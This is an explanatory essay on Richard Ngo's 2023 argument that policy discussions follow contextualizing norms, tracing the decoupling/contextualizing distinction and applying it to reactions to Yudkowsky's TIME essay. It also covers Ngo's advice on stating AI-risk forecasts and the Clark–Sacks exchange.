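# Richard Ngo on Contextualizing Norms in AI Policy Discussions

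## Decoupling, contextualizing and the AI debate of spring 2023

Richard Ngo published the short essay *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* on 1 April 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He argued that when someone in a policy discussion says one outcome is worse than another, people often take it as support for acting on that judgement. Ngo took his vocabulary from a 2018 argument among bloggers, unrelated to AI, about why some disagreements go so badly.

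Ngo is an AI researcher who writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had already debated the difficulty of that problem in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, setting out his own side in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Readers commenting on the new essay brought up an article by Yudkowsky.

### One statistic, two sets of expectations

Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, illustrated the two norms in *Decoupling vs Contextualising Norms* (2018) with the invented statistic that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else. If somebody states this figure in conversation and adds nothing to it, have they done anything wrong?

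Decoupling norms don't require a speaker to address a claim's possible implications. People may judge the claim true or false apart from them, and the speaker may insist that they do. By these norms, what matters is whether the figure is correct, and a listener who responds with worries about prejudice has changed the subject. Under contextualizing norms, a speaker must address certain implications and circumstances of a claim. Here the obvious implication is that one should be wary of blue-eyed people, and a speaker who doesn't address it has been careless at best. Listeners who hold these norms would expect at least a disclaimer that nobody should treat blue-eyed people as criminals.

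Leong has since rewritten the post, and the newer *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* gives each side a speech. The example is now that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the rate of the general population. (Taken literally, this means they commit almost all murders, since they make up about half the population.) The decoupler thinks that adults in a free society should be able to state a truth directly. On this view, compulsory disclaimers are soft censorship. They invite harder censorship later and hinder the intellectual progress that has raised living conditions. The contextualizer replies that nobody is asking for a falsehood, that a disclaimer is easy to add and makes the figure harder for malicious people to exploit, and that only a few charged subjects call for one.

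The two sides agree on the figure but disagree about what the person stating it owes the audience, so better data would not settle the matter. The disagreement also leads each side to doubt the other's character. Leong quotes the blogger John Nerst, who writes that contextualizers see decouplers as lacking empathy for the people under threat, while decouplers see in contextualizers "naked bias and an inability to think straight".

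Leong sees risks in both norms and doesn't choose between them. People can use true statements to ruin a group's reputation, and he thinks it would be naive for the targets of such a campaign to let their opponents hold them to decoupling norms. But almost anyone can dismiss almost anything as part of someone's agenda. He wants some places to keep to decoupling norms. For the rest he appeals to wisdom and admits that he has no simple answer. He also admits that he made his contextualizer sympathetic on purpose and that the two norms are ends of a spectrum. LessWrong's topic page *Decoupling vs Contextualizing* describes them as a spectrum too.

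His example leaves out one good reason for contextualizing, because his contextualizer worries only about harm. Listeners also use context to work out what a speaker means and how far to believe it. Rebecca Brown, in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (2022), gives the example of a clinical trial in which a drug lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease. If you then learn that the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial, you should be less confident in the result, although the data haven't changed. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good your evidence is. Similarly, a member of the Taliban and a lifelong campaigner for women's rights might both say that it is perfectly acceptable for women to stay at home rather than seek paid work, but a listener who took the same message from both would have misunderstood at least one of them.

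So a listener might object that the murder statistic is dangerous to say, or that the speaker probably means more by it than the number. Leong's definitions cover both objections, while Ngo's essay is mostly about the second.

### From a psychologist's term to a rule of debate

"Decoupling" originally referred to a mental ability. The psychologist Keith Stanovich used "cognitive decoupling" for the capacity to keep the information a problem calls for separate from everything else one knows. Lucy Keer, a programmer with a doctorate in physics, reviewed the history in *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) and cited one of his examples. Most university students wrongly accept as valid the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. Hardly anyone accepts that all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, and therefore mice are insects,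 though the two arguments have the same form. People know that roses are living things, and that knowledge affects how they judge the reasoning.

Stanovich credited the idea to a 1987 paper by the psychologist Alan Leslie on how small children pretend. Leslie argued that a child who pretends a banana is a telephone must make a second mental copy of the banana and alter only the copy. Otherwise, the game would corrupt what the child believes about bananas. Keer notes that because toddlers can do this, it is an odd foundation for a theory of what separates rational adults from everyone else.

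Nerst seems to have taken the word from Stanovich only indirectly. The blogger Sarah Constantin had summarised Stanovich's research and speculated about a "cognitive decoupling elite", people comfortable with probabilities, formal rules and playing devil's advocate. Keer borrowed the phrase for her post *The cognitive decoupling elite*, published on 8 April 2018, and later admitted that she had done no background reading for it. Nerst left an appreciative comment under the post the same day. His essay followed on 26 April, and Keer described it as a much clearer summary of the central idea, attached to "a noisily controversial argument-of-the-month".

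The month's main argument was between Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a background in neuroscience, and Ezra Klein, a political journalist at Vox. Harris had invited Charles Murray onto his podcast. Murray is co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence with a notorious chapter on differences in average IQ between racial groups. Vox attacked the conversation, Klein wrote his own long response, and the two eventually recorded a podcast together. Quillette (2018) pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to say what they disagreed about. Both thought nobody should silence Murray. Neither supported his social policies or would commit to a firm position on whether genes contribute to the IQ gap.

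Nerst answered that Harris and Klein disagreed about what sort of discussion they were having. Harris thought it was about science, while Klein thought it was about politics. In *The context is conflict* (2018), Jacob Falkovich sorted Klein's complaints into kinds, and together they are a reasonable list of what a contextualizer may want addressed. Klein objected that Harris and Murray had never mentioned slavery or segregation in more than two hours, and that Americans had long used the belief in black inferiority to excuse oppression. He also objected that they had left out evidence that discrimination itself lowers a group's scores, and that they were two white men having a very old conversation. Harris thought tribal loyalty was making rational discussion impossible. When he said he knew he wasn't thinking tribally, Klein replied that this was their disagreement.

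Nerst called people like Harris high decouplers and people like Klein low decouplers. High decouplers think that once a speaker has said "by X I don't mean Y", others must judge the claim in isolation. Nerst called this disclaimer a magical ritual. He thought that scientists, engineers and analytic philosophers learn to take this way of judging claims for granted, while novelists, journalists and politicians depend for their work on the associations that the ritual is supposed to remove.

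By this point, "decoupling" had moved well beyond its meaning in the rose syllogism. Stanovich used the word for an ability, while Nerst used it for what people think they are entitled to do in an argument. Klein, for instance, could presumably consider a claim about test scores on its own, but he thought it wrong to discuss it that way. Nerst seems to have noticed the difficulty himself, because according to Brown he first described decoupling as a skill that low decouplers lack and then revised this in a follow-up post.

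Leong's post of 14 May 2018 completed the shift from describing decoupling as an ability to describing it as a norm. He also replaced "low decoupling" with "contextualising" because, he explained, he preferred to avoid double negatives. Falkovich had already written about "contextualizers" eight days earlier. The new word was fairer to Klein's side, because it names something these people do rather than only what they fail to do. It also suggests that they all do the same thing. Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, objected in 2019 that nearly everybody expects some context to count and that the real disagreements are over which context.

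The definitions in Ngo's essay don't match those in the current version of Leong's post because Ngo quoted an earlier wording. In that wording, decoupling norms entitle you to have "the truth of your claims" considered apart from their potential implications, while contextualizing norms make it reasonable to expect speakers to address some of those implications. (Another early version also separates the claims from "any context".) In the rewritten post, Leong frames the distinction in terms of rights and responsibilities, and contextualizing norms now concern what kinds of statements are acceptable. The older wording suits Ngo better because it leaves room for his question of what listeners will take a statement to mean, whereas the newer one is largely about whether a responsible person would make the statement.

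The journalist Tom Chivers had already used the distinction in a dispute that resembles the AI case. In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that eugenics would work on humans as it works on cows and roses, and that this was separate from whether to "deplore eugenics on ideological, political, moral grounds". After the outcry, Chivers used Nerst's terms to defend him in an article that Brown cites as "'Eugenics is possible' is not the same as 'eugenics is good'". Dawkins had more or less performed the ritual by allowing that a person might deplore eugenics, though he did not say in that tweet that he deplored it himself.

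### The TIME essay and its readers

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter asked for far too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every such chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

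Most of the trouble came from one sentence, in which Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He was still defending the wording in 2026.

In that sentence, Yudkowsky first ranks two catastrophes and then recommends that governments adopt a policy of accepting a danger and saying so publicly. Readers who concluded that he supported the use of force therefore understood him correctly. It is unclear how much force they thought he supported, and of what kind.

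The essay came up at the White House press briefing the next day, 30 March. According to the White House transcript, a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the open letter requested, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to a "comprehensive process" already under way. The reporter then cited an expert from Yudkowsky's institute who predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and he added, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre referred again to the process, called the prediction "pretty dramatic" and thanked him for the drama. The next questioner apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's recent detention of an American journalist.

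Nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes or nuclear weapons. People in the room found the forecast funny, and no disclaimer about the use of force would have changed that.

VICE focused on Yudkowsky's sentence about nuclear war, under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. He had compared nuclear war with human extinction, and the headline replaced extinction with a technology. He might not mind much, because he believes that developing the technology leads to extinction. But a reader who doesn't share that belief would think he prefers nuclear war to merely having more capable AI.

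The article's second paragraph strays further. VICE writes that Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". In the essay, Yudkowsky proposes airstrikes on data centres and says the enforcing countries should be prepared to risk the nuclear war that might follow, but he doesn't propose using nuclear weapons on countries that refuse to stop. The paraphrase is still partly defensible, because a nuclear power that announces its readiness to risk nuclear war is making a kind of threat, which is how deterrence has always worked.

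A little further down, VICE says Yudkowsky believes that the only way to stop the technology is to take actions that "would inevitably cause a wider war". He had written "some risk". The inevitability is VICE's own forecast, not his stated belief. The article supports it by arguing that neither China nor the United States would let a strike on its soil pass without a military response, which is a serious objection to his proposal.

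To its credit, VICE printed the disputed sentences at length, so readers could check the paraphrase. It also got a harmless detail wrong, changing Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power to a ceiling on "power draw", which means electricity use. Conversational norms don't explain that mistake, which suggests that haste may have affected the rest of the article too.

Ngo's essay came out two days after the briefing and mentions neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, but readers made the connection at once. One commenter quoted the nuclear sentence and tried to explain how people had got it so wrong. Another welcomed the essay as a way to make sense of the angry reactions on Twitter. A third doubted that norms had much to do with those reactions and thought people simply disagreed with Yudkowsky about how far to go. In passing, this commenter described Yudkowsky as regarding airstrikes "leading to global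 nuclear warfare as okay" if they slow AI down. That description is at least as strong as anything in VICE, and it came from a reader of LessWrong, where Ngo thought decoupling norms were very strong.

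## Ngo's argument and his advice to AI safety researchers

That comment is a little awkward for Ngo, because LessWrong is one of his two examples of a setting where people don't hear judgements about outcomes as calls to action. His other example in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* is axiology, the part of ethics that asks which outcomes are better or worse and leaves aside what anyone may do about them. Suppose a philosopher says that, other things being equal, the accidental death of a child is worse than the murder of an old person. Colleagues may disagree, but none will conclude that the speaker wants to kill old people to save children from accidents, because they assume that other constraints apply.

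If you say the same thing at a public meeting on road safety, some of the audience may hear partial support for the killing unless you add qualifications. Ngo doesn't name this way of hearing "X is worse than Y" as support for causing Y in order to avoid X, so this report calls it "the endorsement reading". He writes that listeners can often reasonably interpret a speaker this way. That seems right for policy, where people mostly compare outcomes because they have to choose between them. A finance minister who tells the cabinet that recession is worse than inflation is taking a side on spending, and colleagues would be wrong to hear only a ranking of the two outcomes.

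Ngo thinks policy discussions have contextualizing norms partly for a bad reason: people in politics avoid isolated claims because opponents find them easier to criticise. The good reasons he gives all concern people who would abuse decoupling norms. They could build a stereotype out of true statements about unrepresentative members of a group. For example, a newspaper could report every burglary by a refugee and no other burglaries, and every report would be true. They could also steer a debate towards hypotheticals that put the burden of proof on their opponents, and say when challenged that they were just asking questions. Or they could get an opponent to say something that the media will predictably misinterpret. This last trick is the closest to what happened with the TIME essay, although Yudkowsky wasn't tricked into writing it.

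Ngo doesn't document any of this with a survey or an analysis of an actual debate. He says he is less interested in whether the norms are good than in what they mean for someone who wants to be understood. Readers who have seen politicians answer hypothetical questions will probably accept his premise.

### Preferring a war and refusing to start one

Reading the claim that one outcome is better than another as an endorsement is a mistake only if a person can sincerely rank the two and still refuse to bring about the better one. Ngo gives five reasons someone might refuse, using a war as the lesser evil. He mentions worries about reputation and allies only in a parenthesis and sets them aside. The examples that follow are not his.

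You might think you have a duty not to start wars. A president could believe that a short war would kill fewer people than a neighbouring dictator will over the next decade, and still think it wrong to attack first, much as a surgeon won't kill one patient to save five others with the organs.

You might also worry that endorsing some wars could set a precedent that makes others more likely. If a government invades a neighbour to stop a real massacre, another government can later use the same justification for its own invasion by inventing a massacre.

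Ngo's third reason comes from decision theory, and he puts it in the words of someone who has the power to start a war only because other people "trusted that I wouldn't do it". A parliament might, for example, put a general in charge of its missiles because she has promised never to fire them without its consent. Suppose she later becomes convinced that firing them would save lives. If she were the kind of person who would fire them in that case, and parliament could tell, it would never have given her the command. A general who wants countries to be able to trust their generals therefore has reason to keep the promise even then.

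The fourth reason is based on an epistemic version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In the epistemic version, the players want the same thing but disagree about the facts. For example, two allied governments might both want to save as many lives as possible. The first is sure that bombing a certain laboratory would save a million lives, while the second is sure that it would cost two million. For a second laboratory, their views are reversed. Each government expects its own raid to save a million lives, whatever its ally does. But if both go ahead, each expects a net loss of a million lives compared with both holding back. So a government that bombs alone because it is sure of its facts is defecting against people who share its aims.

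In the moral version, the disagreement is about values instead of facts. One state would fight to abolish monarchy abroad, and another would fight to restore it. They might agree about all the consequences of such wars, and each might still prefer peace, with neither imposing its constitution by force, to a continent where both try.

These last two reasons need some link between your restraint and other people's. In the textbook game, which strangers play once, there is no such link, and the standard advice is to betray. Ngo offers all five reasons only as things a person might think, but he gives part of the argument for a link in *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how alignment researchers came to speed up AI development. He recommends assuming that you are choosing for many more people than yourself, because others may copy you and people who reason as you do will tend to reach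 the same decision. He also thinks it is more dangerous to underestimate your influence than to overestimate it.

Ngo's 2023 argument requires only that sensible people sometimes hold at least one of the five reasons. If they do, you can't tell whether someone would start a nuclear war just from knowing they think extinction would be worse.

Commenters on Ngo's essay discussed a tweet by Yudkowsky that is a clearer case than anything in TIME. Somebody had asked him how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). He answered that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", with some margin and a lasting food supply, because humanity could then still reach the stars someday. According to one commenter, he later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would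 take it as advocating a nuclear first strike. This commenter saw no evidence that he wanted such a strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. The tweet was hard not to read as an endorsement, because Yudkowsky had answered a question about what is allowed with a judgement about which outcomes leave humanity a future.

### What to say and what to leave out

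Ngo's advice is for people used to decoupling norms who speak in places without them, especially in public. They should expect listeners to infer "worth acting on" from "worse". If they only mean to compare outcomes, they should carefully explain that they are setting aside cooperative constraints, roughly his term for the five reasons above. They can still say most things, but it takes more work, and some people may decide that a given statement isn't worth the effort.

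He denies that dropping a statement for this reason is dishonest and calls it "responsiveness to costs of communication". People leave most of what they believe unsaid, without being called liars, because saying it properly would take too long. His defence works best when the listener loses little from the omission, and is weaker when the statement is the speaker's main reason for recommending a policy, because the audience then judges the policy without knowing that reason.

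A commenter who agreed with Ngo went further, arguing that you shouldn't use words you have good reason to believe your audience will hear as something you don't want to say, even if they are the most accurate words you have. The commenter then raised the fair objection that it is easier to learn facts from someone truthful who talks the same way everywhere than from someone who adjusts to each audience.

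Ngo also points out that decouplers already accept constraints of this kind. On LessWrong you can say shocking things about hypothetical murders, but accusing someone of arguing in bad faith requires strong justification. One reader thought he had mixed up the two norms. He replied that he hadn't, because the most taboo thing under decoupling norms is to make "insinuations about the speaker rather than the speech". In a parliament, such insinuations are routine. Each setting therefore lets people say some things freely that would need more care elsewhere, and someone from LessWrong who resents adding disclaimers about war is probably used to adding them about motives.

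Ngo thinks discussions of international policy are in some ways more decoupled than discussions of domestic policy or individual morality. People can advocate a widely supported military intervention without breaking a taboo, but they can't advocate violence by individuals, or by a government against its own citizens. "Decoupled" seems the wrong word for this difference. Listeners correctly understand that someone who calls for an intervention is endorsing it, but they tolerate endorsements of some kinds of force and not others.

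He considers the taboo on the other kinds very important and urges readers neither to break it nor to confuse lawful force with unlawful force. Lawful force comes from legitimate authorities, and he explains legitimacy with the idea of a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without prior agreement because it stands out. Someone who uses unlawful force acts unilaterally and makes it harder for everyone to coordinate to avoid violence. Critics who call treaty enforcement terrorism ignore this distinction, as would an activist who took a call for treaties as permission to burn down a data centre. But Yudkowsky's own proposal is a hard case, because a country that never signed the treaty hasn't accepted the coalition's authority, so an airstrike on its data centre might look lawful only to the countries that signed.

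### Rewording the sentence about nuclear war

One commenter argued that Yudkowsky could have prevented the misreadings of his nuclear sentence only by adding a short lecture on international relations. Someone replied that there were easier fixes, such as replacing "run some risk", which could mean many different things. They argued that most smart people would have picked out the sentences about nuclear exchanges if they had spent "5 minutes by the clock" looking for the places where a misreading would do the most damage. They conceded that readers can't see the misreadings Yudkowsky did prevent by editing. They also had the benefit of hindsight, since everyone in the thread already knew which sentence had caused the trouble. Still, the risk was easy to foresee, because the sentence ranked something above preventing nuclear war and appeared in a mass-market magazine.

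Here is one way to apply Ngo's advice to it. The wording is an illustration and comes from neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky:

> Human extinction would be worse than a nuclear war that left survivors, but that does not justify starting one. I oppose nuclear first strikes and violence by private individuals. Governments should agree to ban large training runs and announce in advance how they will enforce the ban. As a last resort, they should destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even if the country that owns it has nuclear weapons and might retaliate.

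This version is about thirty words longer than the original. The second sentence names the constraints, and the last explains where the risk comes from instead of saying only "some risk". If VICE had been working from this version, it could hardly have written that the author wanted to threaten to nuke countries.

The new version also commits its author to more, because the original sentence leaves open who might use nuclear weapons first and the disclaimer settles that question. This may be a hidden benefit of the advice, or a drawback for a writer who would rather leave the question open. A commenter raised a related worry about deterrence, asking how credible a threat would be if the person making it admitted they would rather not carry it out. Another answered that governments would be making the threat, so Yudkowsky's own credibility hardly matters.

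The rewording makes little difference to the last sentence, which endorses force and ought to sound that way. Readers who think it reckless to bomb a nuclear power will understand the proposal and still think so.

### "90 percent" and what listeners hear in it

Ngo's companion post of 3 April 2023, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, deals with forecasts like the one that had made the White House press room laugh a few days earlier. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty where the odds are unknown. Ngo uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean the chance that your picture of the world is wrong or incomplete in ways you can't directly allow for.

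Under what Ngo calls inside view norms, you report what you believe without adjusting for possibilities you may have missed, while under Knightian norms you adjust first. For example, you might be unable to imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate but still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30 percent, because you don't trust your imagination that far. Ngo finds this reasonable for questions about the distant future, where it is often hard to know what to ask. Someone wondering 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science they knew of or could imagine, and would very likely still have missed computer science.

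He then imagines a conversation between two people with different norms. The first puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 90 percent. The second asks how anyone can be so confident about something unprecedented, for which direct evidence is so hard to find. The first replies that they have thought about it a lot and see "vanishingly few plausible paths to survival". The second says nobody can forecast those paths well enough to justify such a number. Both get frustrated.

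By this point they have hardly discussed AI. The second person thinks that unknowns alone justify more than 10 percent doubt and assumes that the first person has already allowed for them, so 90 percent sounds like a claim to superhuman foresight. Ngo says the same thing kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky and made it much less productive. He adds that most people start with far less respect for Yudkowsky than he had, so they don't bother to argue at all.

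If the first person had opened with the remark about few paths to survival, the second could have asked which paths and why so few. It wouldn't have mattered whether the second person would turn that remark into a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of catastrophe. Ngo's rules for stating risk follow from this:

1. Where possible, talk about your model instead of the world. Say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" and not "we're all going to die".
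2. If you do talk about the world, choose words that would still be accurate if you allowed for much more or much less Knightian uncertainty. His example is "we're probably all going to die".
3. If you give a number, say that it would change under a different view of Knightian uncertainty, as in "90% doom on my inside view".

Ngo's example for the second rule breaks the rule. He has just granted that a listener might reasonably discount the speaker's case to 10 percent, and at 10 percent "probably" is false. "We could all die" would be safer, but it would lose more rhetorical force, and Ngo expects the rules to reduce that force only slightly.

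Some readers doubted that misunderstanding was the main problem. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who had recently argued, in the reader's paraphrase, that civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of such uncertainty. Someone who thinks that won't be persuaded by a change from "over 90 percent" to "at least 10 percent". Ngo agreed that there are deep philosophical disagreements, but he wasn't sure they matter much once people discuss the details of AI. He wrote that the first step is to convince people that the worry "isn't crazy".

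Another objection was that uncertainty about your model needn't make you more hopeful. Suppose you think there is a 70 percent chance that your model is sound, and the model implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. If your estimate without the model would have been 5 percent, the combined figure is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5, or 64.5 percent. If it would have been 50 percent, the combined figure is 78 percent. How much you should lower your estimate therefore depends on what you would have believed without the model, and one commenter did not find that starting point reassuring. Ngo comes close to conceding the objection in an endnote. He says that people, himself included, often round off by adding the Knightian share to whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof. For AI catastrophe, that is usually the side on which everyone survives. He calls this unprincipled, and it is part of why he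 would prefer people not to give numbers in such areas at all.

### Ngo's later doubts about being careful

Ngo has since become suspicious of the request in both posts that researchers choose their words more carefully, although he still holds the ethical views behind the first post. He would rather people overapply the principle of choosing on behalf of many others than underapply it. In recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he defends following cooperative instincts, such as honesty, even without a full theory of why they work. His view of the downsides of staying silent has changed much more than his ethical views.

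The change was already visible in July 2024, when he was working at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* he wrote that it is easy to overrate the effect of negative publicity, and that attempts to avoid it often do more harm than the publicity itself. He added that reputational damage does accumulate over time and encourages people to think in terms of "us vs them". If he is right, people who drop a statement because it might cause an outcry will often lose more than they would have from the outcry.

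By 2026 Ngo had gone further. In an essay that year, he listed "trading off clarity in thinking about politics for conformity" among the alignment community's mistakes, and he quoted the list in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. By then an alignment research organisation, Resolution, had offered him a job and withdrawn the offer. According to Ngo's published account, its leaders feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other people. He runs a politics curriculum whose topics include racial differences in IQ, the subject of Harris and Klein's 2018 dispute.

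In the discussion that followed, Ngo said that most of the advice he gets amounts to "be more careful", and that this "can easily function as a general-purpose suppressant of novel thinking". He pointed out that machine learning researchers could have dismissed the early arguments about AGI on LessWrong in the same way. He admitted that for a period he lashed out more than he now endorses, but said he would still rather err in that direction than be too careful.

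In the same discussion, readers wanted him to condemn the tweets of an account that celebrates deportations and that he had reportedly retweeted. He conceded that the tweets were "not very tasteful" but declined to call them reprehensible, partly because he thinks such condemnations help an illiberal left. He described declining as a form of inaction. By his own 2023 argument, this wouldn't work, because under contextualizing norms an audience that expects a disclaimer and doesn't get one will draw its own conclusion.

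He has also changed his mind about accusations of bad faith. In 2023 he neutrally described LessWrong's high bar for them as a local norm. In *What just happened?* he argues that the alignment community failed to openly recognise who was reasoning from self-interest or lying because of its strong norms of charity and an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public. While writing that essay, he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

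## Whether norms explain the misreading

Ngo's advice to add a disclaimer depends on his explanation of the misreading. If people hear an endorsement because their norms require speakers to rule one out, a disclaimer should be enough. Other writers have explained such misreadings differently, and under some of their explanations a disclaimer would do little good or even make things worse.

### Relevance and the broken washing machine

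Zack Davis objected in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary* (2019) that people really disagree about which context counts. He relies on implicature, the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal sentence. Grice thought that people expect each other to say as much as is useful for the purpose of the conversation and no more, and that they use this expectation to infer what is left unsaid. If you say you ate some of the cookies, others will conclude that you left some, because otherwise you would have said "all".

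Suppose a guest asks where your washing machine is, and you say it's by the stairs, though you know it's broken. Your answer is true, but people who ask for a washing machine usually want to wash clothes, so the guest takes you to mean that they can. Nobody would defend you by appealing to decoupling norms.

Davis's account can explain Ngo's examples too. A ranking is a complete contribution to a seminar on axiology, but in a policy meeting it is relevant only if it bears on the decision, so listeners who are cooperating in the ordinary way supply the missing step and hear an endorsement. A disclaimer should still work, because Grice held that speakers can cancel an implicature by denying it, as in "I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them". But the disclaimer has to deny what listeners have inferred. If they think you favour a nuclear first strike, saying that you regret all loss of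 life won't help.

Davis worries more about people who demand disclaimers than about people who omit them. In his example, Aunt Judith recites Leong's invented murder statistic to her niece Della, who is looking forward to a third date with a blue-eyed man. He argues that Judith is wrong to bring it up because it's useless to Della. After two dates she knows far more about the man than his eye colour, and the statistic might raise her estimate of the chance he'll murder her from one in a million to one in 500,000. But if a film-maker is interviewing murderers in prison and someone asks why so many have blue eyes, it's hard to answer without the statistic. Davis fears that once people accept "contextualizing norms" as a legitimate general standard, anyone can derail a discussion by asking for one disclaimer after another, without showing that any of them matters.

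He admits he can't say what makes a fact relevant. This is a serious gap, because the purpose of the conversation is obvious in all his examples. Klein thought slavery was relevant to a discussion of test scores and Harris didn't, and telling them both to be relevant wouldn't have helped.

### Losing track of "if"

One commenter on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* thought that contextualizing isn't a norm. They argued that most people can't reliably keep two statements and the relation between them in mind. If you tell them that X would imply Y, they forget the relation and remember that you said both X and Y. Readers who know how deterrence works can fit Yudkowsky's nuclear sentence into a familiar pattern, in which nuclear powers draw red lines around many things. Other readers have to keep every clause in mind at once, and they replace the sentence with a simpler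 and crazier one.

If this is right, adding a caveat gives readers one more clause to miss. Someone who reads that extinction would be worse than nuclear war, but that this doesn't justify starting one, may remember only that the author was considering starting a nuclear war. Shorter sentences might help, as would the short lecture on international relations that this commenter had in mind for the TIME essay. But the commenter thought it would be catastrophic for researchers to simplify everything, because they still need complicated ideas to solve alignment.

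The commenter gave no evidence about how much people can hold in mind, and another reader had a different explanation. This reader suspected that people follow implications well enough when they care about the subject, but that some are sure X is false and see no point in reasoning about a world they think can't exist. These people look confused, but when pressed they turn out to be refusing to reason about it. Stanovich's syllogisms give this some support, since what students knew about roses affected how they judged the logic. VICE's headline gives it some support too, because it dropped the extinction half of Yudkowsky's comparison, which a journalist who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone has little reason to mention. A disclaimer about force wouldn't help such a reader, who first needs a reason to take extinction seriously.

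A third commenter pointed out that the sympathetic reading isn't decoupled either. Yudkowsky's sentence mentions only an unspecified risk of a nuclear exchange, not deterrence or red lines, so readers are supplying context whether they take it as a remark about deterrence or as a suggestion to start a nuclear war. This is also a problem for Ngo, because some readers defended Yudkowsky by drawing on his earlier writing, which is a contextualizer's method.

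### Understanding the essay and rejecting it

Perhaps many critics understood Yudkowsky correctly. The commenter who attributed the angry reactions to disagreement thought that anybody who doesn't regard doom as certain will have "massive issues" with going as far as Yudkowsky did. That commenter also objected that under his treaty, producing chips could be enough to start a war, a harsher penalty than almost any existing treaty imposes. Another commenter accepted that nuclear devastation would be preferable if AGI were certain to kill everyone, but called that certainty "a bit scandalous" when nobody has a well-tested theory of how hard alignment is. This second commenter thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed plan with policy experts before making an emotional appeal to millions of TIME's readers.

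Someone replied that the choice is between two risks, so neither has to be certain. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose you think an illegal training run has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and bombing the data centre has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills four billion. If bombing is sure to stop the run, it causes 40 million deaths on average and prevents 800 million. If you put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the chance of war at 20 percent, it causes 800 million and prevents 8 million. A disclaimer changes none of these numbers, so it should have little effect on whether people oppose the plan, although it might change how they describe it.

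Disagreement can also lead to misreading. One commenter wrote that the plan was "at the very least" calling for billions of deaths, because they saw no other realistic outcome. Another replied that the plan might simply stop large training runs. The first commenter had presented their own forecast as something Yudkowsky was calling for, as VICE did when it attributed an inevitable war to him. Critics who expect a policy to end in disaster may easily start saying that its author wants the disaster. A disclaimer addresses only this misreading, not the disagreement that led to it.

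### Jack Clark and David Sacks

Listeners also draw conclusions from who is speaking. Brown gives the example of a doctor who describes an operation by its likely benefits rather than its likely harms. A patient can reasonably hear this as a recommendation. A patient who knew that the doctor earned a fee for each operation might hear a sales pitch instead. Denying this wouldn't help the doctor much, because a greedy doctor would deny it too.

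A commenter on Ngo's essay reported that in 2023, acquaintances in the humanities saw warnings about AI as advertising for the product's power. A disclaimer requires almost no sacrifice, unlike the costly signals that another commenter suggested, such as a start-up founder mortgaging the family home to show investors that they are serious.

An exchange from October 2025 shows what can happen to a warning with plenty of caveats. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light we find "true creatures" instead of a pile of clothes. He said he was "deeply afraid".

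He also said he was optimistic about aligning AI, though success wasn't certain, and that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'". He said current systems didn't think independently about how they would like their successors designed, but he couldn't rule out that they would one day want to. He added in a preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether AI is conscious. At the end he urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on employment, mental health and child safety, and to publish details about misaligned systems.

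The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X. According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was harming start-ups. These remarks are about Anthropic's motives and influence, and don't dispute Clark's description of AI or respond to any of his caveats.

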